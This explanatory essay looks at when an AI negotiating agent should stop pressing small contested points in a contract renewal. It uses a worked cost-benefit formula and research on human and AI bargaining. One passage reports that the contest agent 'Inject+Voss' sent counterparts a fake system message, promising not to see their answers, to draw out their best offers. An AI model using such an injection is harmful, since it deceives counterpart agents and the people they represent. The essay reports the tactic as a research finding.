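# When an AI agent should stop pressing for advantage on low-stakes contested points

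## The decision: a small point still open in a larger dealing

An AI negotiating agent is a program, usually a large language model with access to email or a trading platform, that makes and answers offers on behalf of a person or an organisation. *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (PYMNTS, 2026), a trade-press article, names Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone among the companies whose agents already agree binding terms with suppliers, in more deals than any human team could handle. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) adds the procurement software that negotiates for Boeing and BP, and FishBargain, which haggles for individual sellers on the Chinese second-hand marketplace Xianyu. In Project Deal, an Anthropic experiment, agents traded employees' own belongings for them without human intervention. Coding agents face a similar situation when they propose a change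 to a shared software project and a reviewer objects to a variable's name.

The two sides often settle nearly everything but still disagree over something small. The agent can then keep pressing, give way, or hand the matter to a human. A contract renewal shows what depends on this choice.

A company pays $12,000 a year for software support, and its agent is negotiating next year's contract. The agent and the vendor have agreed on the price and scope, but three points are still in dispute. Even if the vendor gets its way on all three, renewing is worth $3,000 more to the company than its best alternative, a rival firm's offer.

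| Contested point | Company wants | Vendor wants | Worth to the company | Share of the $3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to pay | 45 days | 30 days | about $40 | 1.3% |
| Cap on next year's price rise | 3% | 5% | about $180 | 6% |
| Liability for damage the vendor causes | a higher limit | a lower limit | about $900 | 30% |

The $40 is roughly the interest on $12,000 for fifteen extra days at 8% a year. The $180 is 2% of $12,000, or $240, multiplied by a 75% chance that the company renews again, assuming the vendor would raise the price as far as the cap permits. The $900 is much less certain because it depends on estimates of how often the vendor might do serious damage and how much of the loss the company would have to bear.

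### The vocabulary of bargaining

The company is the agent's principal, the party the agent acts for. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a survey by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues of how AI agents may affect markets, uses "principal" for anyone who deploys an agent, so the vendor is also a principal if an agent replies on its behalf. From the company's side, the vendor is the counterpart, whether a person or an agent writes its messages.

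The rival firm's offer is the company's best alternative to a negotiated agreement (BATNA), which is what it would do if it reached no agreement with the vendor. Harvard Law School's Program on Negotiation advises negotiators to list their alternatives, evaluate them, pick the best and use it to calculate a reservation value, the worst terms they would accept before preferring the alternative. If the company accepted the vendor's version of all three open points, the most it would pay is $15,000, so that is its reservation value. The $3,000 difference between that and the $12,000 it will pay is its surplus.

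The vendor also has a reservation value, which the company's agent does not know. The bargaining zone is the range where the two sides' limits overlap. In a simple example from *Negotiation Impasses* (Schweinsberg, Thau and Pillutla, 2022), a seller would take $200 and a buyer would pay $230, so any price between those limits suits both better than no sale. *Embracing Complexity* (Boothby, Cooney and Schweitzer, 2023), a review of the research, describes a good alternative as among the greatest sources of power in a negotiation. But that power is hard to use on a very small point. The company can threaten to go to the rival over fifteen days' credit worth $40, but carrying out the threat would cost it $3,000, and a vendor with any idea of the rival's offer can work that out.

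A negotiation that ends or stalls without agreement is an impasse. Schweinsberg and colleagues distinguish impasses that both sides want, impasses that one side forces on the other, and impasses that neither side wants. When they surveyed people about their most recent negotiation to end without agreement, 44% said that neither side had wanted the impasse. They also cite earlier research in which 55% of 25 million eBay negotiations ended in impasse. That rate is probably a poor guide to contract renewals, since an eBay buyer and seller are usually strangers haggling over one price, and either can quickly find someone else. The company and its vendor have worked together for a year and have already settled most of the contract. If they fail to agree on the payment term, it will almost certainly be an impasse that neither wanted.

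The number of open issues matters as much as the distance between the sides. Bargaining over a single issue tends to be distributive, which Ethical Systems, a business-ethics organisation, defines as a direct conflict in which one party gains what the other loses. With several issues, the parties can trade. The Program on Negotiation's *integrative negotiation* entry gives the example of a job offer, where the employer and the candidate negotiate salary, benefits and start date and seldom care about them in the same proportions. The same holds for the support contract. Fifteen days of credit are worth $40 to the company, but a vendor short of cash might value them at several times that, in which case the company can trade them for a concession on another issue.

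### How a contested point can end

Suppose the agent turns to the payment term. These are the possible endings:

- The agent wins the point and the vendor grants 45 days.
- The agent accepts the vendor's 30 days.
- They split the difference, at 37 or 38 days.
- They trade, the agent taking 30 days and getting the 3% price cap in return.
- They leave the point open, sign the rest, and rely on last year's wording or the general law to fill the gap.
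- One side walks away from the whole contract.
- The agent refers the point to a human, who chooses among the other endings.

Several of these endings are easy to overlook while arguing about who is right. To make a trade, the agent must know how its principal ranks the points and find out how the counterpart ranks them. An agent that has spent six messages defending 45 days on its merits has learned neither. Leaving a point open may get the rest signed, but the risk depends on the point. The Program on Negotiation's *logrolling* entry calls this a partial impasse and gives the example of a divorcing couple who divide most of their property but leave a few disputed items in storage indefinitely. An unsettled payment date would be a similar nuisance, while an unsettled liability clause could lead to a lawsuit. Once talks have stalled, the choice of ending depends on why they stalled.

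Referral and escalation need to be distinguished because people in offices commonly use "escalate" for both. An agent refers a point when it passes the decision to its principal or another responsible human on its own side. It escalates when it raises the pressure on the counterpart, for example by threatening to cancel, writing to the vendor's chief executive, or complaining in public. Liang and Xu evidently mean referral when they list "escalation protocols" next to human sign-off among the safeguards of commercial procurement systems. The ambiguity could do real harm in an instruction. "Escalate if the vendor refuses" may be meant to bring the question back to a purchasing manager, but an agent that misreads it could send the vendor's director a complaint about $40.

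Some systems require the agent to consult a human negotiator before closing any deal. INSEAD Knowledge, the business school's magazine, calls this "semi-automation", in contrast to full automation, where the agent closes alone. The final consultation catches a bad contract but does much less to prevent the agent from pressing when it should have stopped, since the human sees the finished terms only after the agent has sent the messages that secured them. Shahidi and colleagues treat the more general skill of knowing when to act alone and when to defer to the principal as a central problem in designing agents.

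### What makes a point low-stakes

A contested point is low-stakes when it is worth little to the principal compared with the rest of the dealing, counting precedent and principle as well as money. The comparison should be with the surplus rather than the contract's price, because the company would pay most of the $12,000 price to some vendor in any case. The company stands to gain $3,000 from dealing with this particular vendor. The liability clause is worth $900, which is only 7.5% of the price but nearly a third of that gain. On money alone, the payment term and probably the price cap are low-stakes, but the liability clause is not.

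The money directly at stake can be a misleading measure of how much a point matters, and the most familiar reason is precedent. If the company has 300 suppliers of this size and they compare notes, a reputation for settling at 30 days could cost it $40 with each of them, or $12,000 in total, which is the price of the whole support contract. The effect is smaller with a single vendor, but next year's talks still start from this year's concession, and a price rise the company accepts stays in the base for every later rise. Schweinsberg and colleagues point out that a negotiator may even prefer an impasse to an acceptable deal in order to look tough to the wider market, so a refusal that seems irrational within one negotiation makes sense across many.

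An expected value also doesn't show how the losses are distributed. The $900 might stand for a 1% chance of a $90,000 loss. The clause would then cost the company nothing in nearly every year, but a single bad year might put it out of business. Only a large firm can treat the average as the price of the clause.

Principle can make a point matter less or more than its dollar value suggests. If the company is a public body that must by law pay within 30 days, its agent should not ask for 45, and the $40 should not count as a gain. If the company has promised its own customers a certain level of protection against software failures, the agent may not be free to trade away the liability clause for either $900 or $2,000.

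These considerations mostly make small points look bigger, which is a reason to be somewhat suspicious of them. Almost any demand can seem important because it might set a precedent, so an agent can easily justify sending one more message. But a precedent has little effect unless other parties learn of it. If the vendor's other customers never see the contract and the company's other suppliers never hear of it, the payment term is worth $40 and perhaps a little more next year.

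### How an agent's persistence differs from a person's

People drop small points largely because arguing takes time and effort. A purchasing manager whose time costs $60 an hour uses up the entire value of the payment term in forty minutes of arguing. The manager will usually lose interest well before then, so nobody has to write a rule about when to stop.

An agent is under almost no such pressure to stop. Classic models of bargaining assume that both sides are impatient because time and attention are scarce, but Shahidi and colleagues argue that an AI agent is limited by computing power instead. It can start negotiations earlier, such as in January 2026 for a summer 2027 rental, run many at once and keep each going for longer. It can also continue through repeated failures far more easily than a human. They expect that an agent's price may rise with the computing power it uses, but one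 more message about a payment date still costs almost nothing.

A message that takes an agent little effort to send may take much more effort to handle. If a salesperson answers for the vendor, every message takes up the salesperson's time. Shahidi and colleagues describe the same imbalance in hiring, where employers have to screen a flood of customised applications that took little effort to produce. Delay can also hurt the principal. Liang and Xu observe that a round between two agents takes seconds, while the real time that passes for the principal depends on human review and approvals. They therefore distinguish the patience a firm writes into its agent's instructions from the firm's actual tolerance for delay. The two mostly match when a person negotiates, but an agent's patience has to be set by someone, who may set it badly.

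Their experiments give some idea of how long agents keep bargaining when only their instructions restrain them. In the core set of 2,160 negotiations, two copies of the same model bargained over the quantity and price of a supply contract for at most ten rounds. They reached agreement 98.9% of the time and took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with the 1.25 that would be efficient according to economic theory. The strongest models took longer than the weakest (3.25 rounds against 2.75), but their contracts realised more of the available value (98.9% against 91.0%), so some of the extra bargaining was useful. The results don't suggest stubbornness, but the set-up made it unlikely because failure paid both sides nothing, and the agents were negotiating a whole contract from the start, with no nearly finished deal to put at risk over a remainder.

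Fatigue is the other limit on human bargaining that agents lack. Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* describes a contest at MIT in which entrants wrote instructions for agents that then held more than 180,000 negotiations with one another, over a chair, a rental contract and a job. The winning agent reasoned through its goals and possible concessions before making offers, and an agent can keep up that preparation across thousands of talks, which no person could do. But an agent with a poor sense of what matters doesn't tire either, and will press the 45 days as attentively in the twentieth message as in the first.

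A person also remembers past favours, such as the vendor's engineer coming in on a Sunday last March, but an agent may not. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) argues that agents may also lack the stable reputation that long-term give and take requires, because people can start and end them at will. An operator can supply the missing memory by storing notes on each vendor and loading them before every session. Otherwise, each session begins as a dealing between strangers, with no past goodwill to consider and, as far as the agent can tell, no future dealings in which goodwill would matter.

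People who deploy negotiating agents tend to ask for the best result they can get, some in strong terms. Walsh writes that many entrants in the MIT contest assumed a ruthless agent would do best, and PYMNTS quotes one entrant's wording: "fairness or perception does not matter — only winning". A human employee told to "get us the best terms" understands the unstated limits, including that nobody wants to lose the vendor over two weeks' credit. An agent may understand them too, but the principal cannot count on that. Nor can the principal cover every case in advance, since, as Shahidi and colleagues point out, people cannot state all their preferences and agents misread some of those they do state. The company may well have told its agent that it likes to pay late, but it is less likely to have said how much it would give up to do so.

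## What another round is worth

The vendor has refused the company's 3% price cap. The agent can accept the vendor's 5% or send one more message asking for 3%. The difference is worth $180 to the company.

If the agent accepts, the company renews on the vendor's terms and has its surplus of $3,000. Call this S. If the agent presses, the vendor may agree, with probability p, and the company then has S plus the value of the point, g. The vendor may instead drop the whole renewal, with probability q, which leaves the company with the rival's offer and no surplus. Otherwise the vendor refuses again, the agent accepts 5%, and the company has S as before. Whatever happens, the extra round costs something in time and computing, c, and does some harm to the relationship and the company's reputation, r. On average, pressing is worth

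(1 − q) × S + p × g − c − r

while accepting is worth S. Take S away from both, and the agent should press only if

**p × g > q × S + c + r**

Here q covers only the breakdown risk that the extra message adds. If a competitor is about to buy the vendor and cancel its small contracts, that risk exists whether or not the agent presses, so q excludes it.

Suppose the chance of winning is 20%, the added breakdown risk is 1%, and the agent allows $2 for time and $10 for harm to the relationship. The expected gain is 20% of $180, or $36. The expected cost is $30 from the breakdown risk plus the $2 and $10, or $42, so the agent should stop.

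If the rival's offer were nearly as good, renewing would be worth only $300. The breakdown risk would then cost $3 instead of $30, the total cost would fall to $15, and the agent should press, even though the price cap is unchanged. The better the deal already in hand, the less reason the agent has to spend another round on a small point.

With S back at $3,000, the agent breaks even when q × $3,000 equals the $24 of the gain left after subtracting the costs of time and the relationship, so the break-even q is 0.8%. Pressing pays only if fewer than one vendor in 125 would walk away because of the message. The price of time hardly matters here, because the round would still cost $40 if messages were free.

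On the same figures, the payment term isn't worth a round even if the agent is certain to win it, since $40 is less than $42. The liability clause is clearly worth one, with an expected gain of $180, and remains so until the breakdown risk reaches 5.6%. If the agent is going to write about liability anyway, it can consider adding the price cap to the same message, since it will already have spent the $2 and probably most of the $10, and only the extra risk from the second request counts.

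*The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) compares two reasons for bargainers to settle, their impatience and the risk that talks break down. An AI agent has almost no impatience, but its principal still faces the risk of breakdown. In *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen, 2020), two players each choose how tough to be, and toughness raises both a player's share and the chance that both get nothing. The expected loss from a little more toughness is the rise in breakdown probability times the share the player would lose, which is q × S in different notation. A player with a larger share therefore has less reason to push. The model doesn't tell us how large q is, though. Half of all negotiations break down in Rasmusen's first example, but almost none do under a different formula.

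### The chance of winning and the value of the point

The principal gets the benefit of a win, so the principal has to supply g. An agent that knows only that "the company wants 3%" cannot tell a $180 point from a $900 one. It can also overstate g by assuming it will win everything it asks for. If the vendor's most likely concession is a 4% cap, the point is worth about $90, and the expected gain from the round falls by half to $18.

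The best basis for p is a record of how often this vendor, or similar vendors, conceded the same clause after already refusing. A success rate taken from first requests will be too high, because a vendor that has refused twice is less likely to agree than one that has not yet been asked.

Without a record, the agent has to rely on its own judgement, which tends to be optimistic. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, ran 60 three-round debates among ten language models and had each model privately rate its chance of winning after every speech. The two sides' chances should add up to 100%, so the average should be 50%. It was 72.9% after the opening speeches and rose to 83.3% after the closing ones, even though the models had by then heard the other side's case. College debaters in an earlier study the paper cites were also overconfident, at 65% on average,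 but their estimates varied much more.

Those models date from early 2025, but *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) also found that agents that deliberated together grew more confident. Their confidence rose by 10.5 points when their final answer was wrong and by 5.5 when it was right.

This evidence comes from debates rather than contract negotiations, so it doesn't justify adding ten percentage points to p. But a rise of that size would change the decision. At 20% the agent should drop the price cap, while at 30% the expected gain is $54 and it should press. An agent that grows more optimistic with each message it sends will therefore keep finding reasons to send another.

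Giving the agent a starting figure helps. When Prasad and Nguyen told models debating copies of themselves that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, the models' opening estimates averaged exactly 50%, compared with 64% without that information. The average still rose to 57% by the end. A principal with records could therefore set p itself and let the agent raise it only when the vendor has conceded something.

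### The risk of losing the whole deal

People seem to make the opposite mistake with q. Hart, Bear and Ren (2024), in *Research*, summarise seven studies of job offers with 3,338 participants. On a seven-point scale, candidates rated the risk of losing an offer by negotiating at about 4.6, and managers at about 3.5. In a survey of 1,496 managers, 94% of the offers they had made in their careers had stood. Business Insider reports that the managers had made an average of 26.9 offers and withdrawn 1.73 after negotiation, or about 6%.

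Hart and colleagues advise candidates to worry less, which is probably right when a salary is at stake, since several thousand dollars a year can justify the risk. But the same risk can easily be too large for a single clause. Here, 6% of $3,000 is $180, which is the whole value of the price cap.

The 6% can't be used directly in the test. It describes whole negotiations, so it is too high for a single message. It is also a share of all offers, including those candidates accepted without negotiating, so it is too low for the ones they did negotiate. And a software vendor that loses a paying customer is in a different position from an employer with other applicants. One percent is a plausible guess for a late message about a price cap.

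A company's own records may not show whether another round is worth it either. If the company has pressed 300 suppliers on a late clause and none has walked away, the true breakdown rate could still be as high as 3 in 300, or 1%, by a common statistical rule of thumb. That is above the 0.8% at which another round on the price cap stops being worthwhile. The company would need about 375 such cases with no breakdowns to be reasonably sure that pressing is worthwhile.

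S is easier to estimate, because the company has the rival's offer in writing and can compare the two, but the agent may ignore it. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) reports an experiment in which language models haggled over the sale of a house from strong and weak bargaining positions. Most models playing the buyer anchored on $225,000 in either position, and some playing the seller barely conceded even when weak. A negotiator that behaves the same way with a good alternative as with a poor one is not using S. If the renewal then collapses, the company, not the agent, bears the loss.

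### The company's time and the vendor's

The $2 for c covers the two minutes a purchasing manager, at $60 an hour, needs to read the agent's update. Computing adds a few cents. Delay costs nothing while the old contract is still running. Once it has expired, each week without a new one costs the company about $58 of its $3,000, which is more than all the other costs of the round together. So c depends mostly on when the old contract expires, and the agent needs to know that date. Agents may give delay too little weight even when it is costly. In experiments by Liang and Xu, agents secured about 95% of the available surplus before the researchers charged for delay, and only about 66% after.

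The test leaves out the vendor's time because the company doesn't pay for it. Suppose a salesperson needs twenty minutes to read the message, check with the finance department and reply. At the same hourly rate, that is $20, ten times what the company spends. Two such exchanges use $40 of the vendor's time, as much as the payment term is worth to the company. The salesperson may not calculate the total but will notice the lost time. The resulting ill will affects the company mostly through r, and also through q if the salesperson decides that this customer is more trouble than it's worth.

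British employers and public bodies already face a version of this. According to Scottish Legal News' *AI-assisted complaints fuel workplace disputes as new employment laws loom*, one in three UK employers with a growing number of workplace disputes say AI-written complaints are a significant cause. In *The end to governing in prose*, Loosemore (2026) writes that officials in British public services used to treat the effort of writing a claim as a rough sign that the claimant was sincere and in need, and that AI has removed that effort.

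The same probably holds in bargaining. When a purchasing manager wrote a third letter about a clause, the vendor could tell that the company cared about it, because the manager had other work to do. A third message from an agent shows very little, so persistence that takes the sender no effort should also lower p. If the vendor uses an agent too, replying takes up almost none of its staff's time and this part of the ill will shrinks, though the vendor may still mind the demand itself.

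### Putting a price on the relationship

The company can value a relationship in dollars as the surplus it expects from future dealings. Another round costs that surplus multiplied by how much the round lowers the chance of dealing again. If next year's renewal would also be worth $3,000, a cost of $10 corresponds to the chance of renewal falling by a third of a percentage point, from 75% to about 74.7%.

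This is easy to underestimate because the drop seems small and the relationship may last for years. If the two sides have a 75% chance of renewing each year, the surplus that depends on next year's renewal is about $12,000, and the same drop costs $40. A breakdown this year would probably also reduce the chance of renewing next year. If it ended that chance, the 1% risk of a breakdown would cost a further $22.50. The $10 is therefore more likely too low than too high, at least for a vendor the company hopes to keep.

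Few people have measured such a value directly. Macchiavello and Morjaria (2015), in *The Value of Relationships*, did so in the Kenyan rose trade, where exporters and foreign buyers have no enforceable contract. An exporter can break its promise and sell the roses at the Dutch auctions, and a buyer can refuse to pay by claiming they arrived in bad condition. If both keep their word even in the week when the roses would fetch most at auction, often the week of Valentine's Day, then the future of the relationship must be worth at least as much to them as what they could gain by breaking it that week. Across 189 relationships, this lower bound averaged 384% of a week's revenue, and it rose with the age of the relationship.

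The buyer's part was 270%. For a contract of $12,000 a year, that would be about $620. The comparison is loose, since courts do enforce support contracts, but it suggests a customer's relationship with a supplier can be worth several times the price cap.

*When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) models how bargaining uses up this value. A seller's pricing agent makes repeated offers to a buyer's agent, which has a cap on what it may pay. The model divides the seller's profit in each period by a number called relationship distance, which starts at 1. An offer above the cap increases the distance in proportion to the excess, provided the buyer can tell which seller made the offer. The distance then shrinks back towards 1.

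With Xie's values for goods worth between 1 and 3, an offer 0.2 above the cap raises the distance to 1.3. If the seller then keeps to the cap, its profit is 23% lower in the next period, 19% lower in the one after, and 10% lower in the fifth. The pricing agent should hold back whenever the discounted future loss is at least as large as the present gain. More frequent dealings multiply the loss but don't change the gain from a single offer.

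In this model, a rejected offer also does damage because it reveals what the seller would charge if it could. The one-round test therefore has r as a separate term, since the company incurs it whether or not it wins the point. This can happen even if the counterpart has no feelings. Xie treats distance as a summary of how the buyer's principal has programmed its agent to respond to such an offer, for example by searching elsewhere, and shows how distance can represent the chance that the buyer keeps the seller.

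The model is theoretical, with no data from real agents, and it describes a seller overcharging. Applying it to a customer that asks for too much is an extrapolation, though a fairly natural one. The training problem applies to either side. An agent that learns only from the margin on the current deal doesn't account for the future loss, which its principal bears in later years.

### Looking only one round ahead

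The test compares stopping now with pressing once and then stopping, so it ignores anything a message might make possible later. In *Selecting Computations*, Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) studied the same shortcut in programs that decide how long to think before acting. They found that it tends to stop too early, because changing a decision often takes more than one step. They also proved that when the one-step rule favours continuing, the best possible rule does too. The same reasoning applies to bargaining, because pressing once and then stopping is one of the agent's options. If that option is better than stopping now, the best plan must also be better than stopping now. If the inputs are right, the agent can trust the test when it favours pressing but should check again when it favours giving way.

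For most small disputes, the agent needs to look only one step ahead. According to *PROSE* (2026), a paper on choosing partners in distributed machine learning, this one-step rule is optimal if the expected gain from each further step never rises and the cost never falls. Repeated demands usually meet this condition, because each refusal makes the next one more likely and each message annoys the vendor a little more. But the agent has to update its estimates. If it still puts p at 20% after the fifth refusal of the liability clause, it will find the sixth message as attractive as the first, which is one reason to have rules that cover many rounds.

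The condition fails when the agent can learn something from a round. *Learning While Searching in the Continuous-Time Parking Problem* (2026) shows numerically that the one-step rule is not optimal in general for a driver who learns while looking for a space. Suppose the agent asks the vendor why it wants the 5% cap. The question can't win the point, so p is zero and the question fails the test. But there may be a 30% chance of learning that the vendor is short of cash and would give up the cap in return for payment in 30 days. If the vendor would accept that trade four times in five, proposing it has an expected gain of $144 and costs $42, for a net gain of $102. A 30% chance of that gain is worth about $31. A polite question carries almost no breakdown risk and costs perhaps $12, so the agent should ask.

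Even a plain refusal can be useful to a company with 300 similar suppliers, because it improves the estimate of p for the others. This is a good reason to try the price cap on a few suppliers and record their answers, but it is little reason to send the same vendor a sixth message.

### When the guesses are wrong by a factor of two

Nobody will know p or q to within a few percent, so it matters how far off the estimates can be before the decision changes. The table uses the same chance of winning and the same costs for all three points, and lets each input be half or double its assumed value.

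| Contested point | Expected gain | Expected cost | Decision | Wrong guesses needed to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to pay | $8 | $42 | Stop | Three |
| Price cap | $36 | $42 | Stop | One |
| Liability | $180 | $42 | Press | Three |

The decisions on the payment term and the liability clause are fairly safe. Another round on the payment term would be worthwhile only if at least three estimates were wrong, all in ways that understated the case for it. For instance, the chance of winning and the value of the point could both be double the estimates, and the breakdown risk half. The decision on the liability clause is about as safe, except that the $900 figure could easily be off by more than a factor of two.

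The decision to stop on the price cap is a close one. Doubling p or g, or halving q or S, would change it to "press". Doubling or halving c or r would not, so an agent with limited time to improve its estimates should work on the other four. The ranking of the three points is more reliable than any single decision. All three face the same costs, so errors in q, S, c and r can't change which one most deserves another round.

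A wrong decision on a close call also costs the company little. If the figures are right and the agent presses for the price cap anyway, the company loses $6 on average. If the chance of winning was actually 40% and the agent stopped, the company missed an expected $30, the cost of half an hour of the purchasing manager's time.

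## What hard bargaining gains and what it costs

The 20% chance of winning the price cap, the 1% breakdown risk and the $10 for harm to the relationship were all guesses. Researchers have measured related quantities, first in negotiations between people and more recently in those between AI agents. They have fairly good evidence on what hard bargaining gains but less on what it loses, because hardly any of them followed the two sides after the deal.

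### People bargaining with people

A hard bargainer opens with an extreme demand and makes few, small concessions, while a soft one opens nearer the middle and concedes more readily. *Being Tough or Being Nice?* (Hüffmeier, Freund and colleagues, 2014) pooled earlier studies of people dividing a fixed amount. Hard bargainers did better economically, but soft bargaining left people feeling better about the negotiation.

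That result covers toughness over a whole negotiation, including the opening demand. The company's agent has already made its opening demand and is now deciding whether to send one more message about $180. If most of the advantage comes from opening high, repeating "3%" to a vendor that has already refused will earn much less than the pooled result suggests.

Bad feelings about a negotiation can matter long after it ends. Curhan, Elfenbein and Kilduff (2009), in *Getting Off on the Right Foot*, asked people how they felt about negotiating a job offer and surveyed them again a year later. Those who had felt better about the negotiation were more satisfied with their pay and their job, and less inclined to leave. The economic value of the deal predicted none of this. An employer who wins one last concession from a candidate may therefore save a few hundred dollars but get an employee who is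 more inclined to quit.

The study wasn't an experiment, and someone who likes an employer from the start will probably enjoy both the negotiation and the job. It also recorded intentions to leave rather than departures. An employee deals with the employer every day, while a vendor's salesperson may not think about the customer between renewals. The harm to the relationship, r, is probably smaller for a support contract than for a job, but setting it at zero would be a mistake.

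The largest body of evidence on how people bargain comes from eBay, where buyers can offer less than the listed price and sellers can make a counteroffer. *Sequential Bargaining in the Field* (Backus, Blake and colleagues, 2020) analysed more than 25 million listings. People were especially likely to make and accept offers halfway between the two most recent offers, a habit that standard theories of bargaining don't explain.

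The halfway point on the price cap is 4%, which is worth $90 to the company, half as much as 3%. If the chance of winning doubles to 40%, the expected gain stays at $36. But proposing 4% probably does less harm than asking for 3% again, because it offers the vendor a concession. If it halved both the breakdown risk and the damage to the relationship, the cost would fall from $42 to $22. The agent should then propose 4%, even though a third request for 3% isn't worth making.

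The doubling is an assumption, and eBay is again only a loose guide to contract renewals. The halfway point also depends on where each side started. If an agent had opened at 1%, 3% would have looked like the fair compromise, but a vendor that expects a low opening can open at 7%.

### Warm and dominant agents

The MIT contest described in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of bargaining styles in AI agents. In the first round, 254 entrants wrote instructions for agents that haggled over a used table. In the final round, 197 agents negotiated over a chair, a job contract and a rental contract. In each round, every agent met every other agent in both roles, for example once as landlord and once as tenant, for a total of 180,098 negotiations across the two rounds.

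All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The organisers told each agent to pretend it had never learned anything about negotiation and to take its whole strategy from the entrant's text. They also told it what its best alternative was, such as a used-furniture shop's price for the chair, and reminded it that it could walk away.

Agents reached a deal in 68% of the chair negotiations, 69% of the job negotiations and 63% of the rental negotiations, compared with 98.9% in Liang and Xu's experiments, where both sides got nothing if they failed to agree. In the rental negotiations, individual agents' deal rates ranged from 39% to 87%. These agents shared a model and a set of opponents, so their instructions alone made one agent more than twice as likely as another to reach a deal.

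To find out which instructions helped, Vaccaro and colleagues had a larger model, GPT-4.5, rate each entrant's text from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and an understanding of the other side's needs) and for dominance (firmly advocating one's own needs, for example by opening high or using a good alternative as leverage). An agent could score high on both. One of the researchers rated a fifth of the texts by hand, and the ratings agreed well with the model's (0.78 for warmth and 0.76 for dominance, where 1 is perfect).

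Warm agents reached more deals in every kind of negotiation, but they got less from the deals they reached, while dominant agents got more from theirs. In the job and rental negotiations, warm agents still earned more points overall because the additional deals outweighed the weaker terms.

A tough agent has to gain more from each deal to make up for the ones it loses. In the chair negotiations, the average agent came out $27.64 ahead of its best alternative per negotiation, counting failures as zero, or about $41 per completed sale. An agent that closed only 58% of its sales would need nearly $48 from each to do equally well. The two sides together gained about $81 from a typical sale, so that agent would have to take 59% of the gain instead of half.

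Making up for a lost deal is hard but possible when the whole price is being negotiated. The agent has much less room to do so when only a small point is open, since even winning the price cap outright would add only 6% to the company's surplus.

Some entrants combined the two styles. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), a press release about the contest, describes an agent called "Therapist 2.0", which was told to build rapport above all and then use what it learned to extract every bit of value. It did well at both reaching deals and claiming value. "The Art of the Deal", an agent told that only winning mattered, lost so many counterparts that it struggled to claim much value.

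These results are associations. Entrants chose their own styles, and the statistical model included only warmth and dominance, so warm instructions may have done well partly because better negotiators wrote them. Entrants seem to have drawn the opposite lesson from the first round. Among the 157 who took part in both rounds, the average agent became colder and more dominant after they saw the first round's results. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest competitive pressure as a reason. A company tuning its agent against last quarter's prices could also make it colder and more dominant, because good prices are easier to see in the records than deals that never happened.

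### The impression an agent leaves

The contest also scored the impression each agent left on its counterpart, and warm agents scored higher. After a negotiation, the counterpart agent answered a standard questionnaire for human negotiators, covering fairness, the relationship, and satisfaction with the terms and the process.

It isn't obvious what an AI agent's satisfaction means, so Vaccaro and colleagues compared AI answers with human ones. They took transcripts from another study in which people had negotiated and then filled in the questionnaire. A separate AI agent read each transcript from the person's side and answered the same questions without seeing the person's answers. Across 228 cases the two sets of scores correlated at 0.576, so the AI's scores accounted for about a third of the variation in people's. The AI's scores are useful for ranking agents over hundreds of negotiations,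 but they are a poor guide to whether a particular salesperson is annoyed.

An agent can get a good result and still leave a good impression. The agent that earned the most points in the job and rental negotiations prepared carefully before making any offer, and it also left the second-best impression. "Inject+Voss", one of the best agents at claiming value, ranked near the bottom on impressions. It sent counterparts a fake system message that asked for their best and final offers and promised that the agent wouldn't see the answers.

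A company with a small point to settle would do better to copy the preparation. An agent that knows its principal's priorities can concede the payment term early and hold firm on the liability clause. The contest doesn't show how a bad impression affects later negotiations, because agents had no memory of any earlier meeting with each other.

### Aggressive instructions with real goods

The MIT agents bargained for points and imaginary furniture, but Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used real belongings, including a snowboard, a broken folding bike and 19 ping-pong balls. In December 2025, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they would sell or buy, at what price, and how their agent should behave. One employee wanted "to be thought of as nice and not a haggler", while another asked his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first".

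The agents then traded without consulting anyone. Anthropic ran the market four times with the same people and goods, and told participants afterwards which run counted. In that run the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two of the other runs, each participant had a 50% chance of getting a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5.

Sellers who had asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher on average. After Anthropic adjusted for asking price, the difference shrank to about $1 and was no longer statistically significant. Buyers who had asked for aggressive bargaining saved no measurable amount. The table shows the estimates, with approximate 95% ranges calculated from the published p-values.

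| Comparison | Estimated effect | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive seller, chance of selling an item | +5 points | −8 to +18 points |
| Aggressive seller, price received | +$0.95 | −$0.75 to +$2.65 |
| Aggressive buyer, price paid | +$0.56 | −$3.35 to +$4.45 |
| Stronger model selling, price received | +$2.68 | +$0.25 to +$5.10 |
| Stronger model buying, price paid | −$2.45 | −$4.40 to −$0.50 |

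Items sold for about $20 on average, so the results are compatible with aggressive buyers saving about a sixth or overpaying by more than a fifth. The effect was not significant, but 69 people were too few to show whether instructions make a difference. The stronger model's advantage is better established, partly because Anthropic assigned the models at random, while participants chose their own instructions.

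Controlling for the asking price may also remove part of the effect of aggression. A high opening demand is a central tactic of hard bargaining, so if aggressive owners asked for more because they were aggressive, some of the $6 is due to the tactic. But they may have asked for more only because they owned better things, in which case none of it is. The data can't separate these explanations. The smaller figure is more relevant to a late message about a price cap, because the opening demands have already been made.

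In Project Swap, a trading experiment from September 2026, hardball agents reportedly did slightly better, while cooperative agents gave way so that others could trade. This roughly fits Project Deal's figures, since a gain of a dollar or two on a $20 item is within the range for sellers. When an agent steps aside for someone else's trade, the market may gain but the agent's principal loses, and an average over the whole market would hide that loss. A company should want its agent to give way on the payment term because the company is better off signing, not out of general helpfulness.

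The MIT results are harder to reconcile with Project Deal, because instructions made such a large difference in the MIT contest. This is probably partly because GPT-4o-mini was told to forget everything it knew about negotiation, while Claude kept its own habits and received the owner's preferences as well. Project Deal also had many buyers and sellers in one market, so an agent that put off one buyer could turn to another. Adding "be firm" to a current model's instructions may therefore change the outcome much less than the MIT contest suggests.

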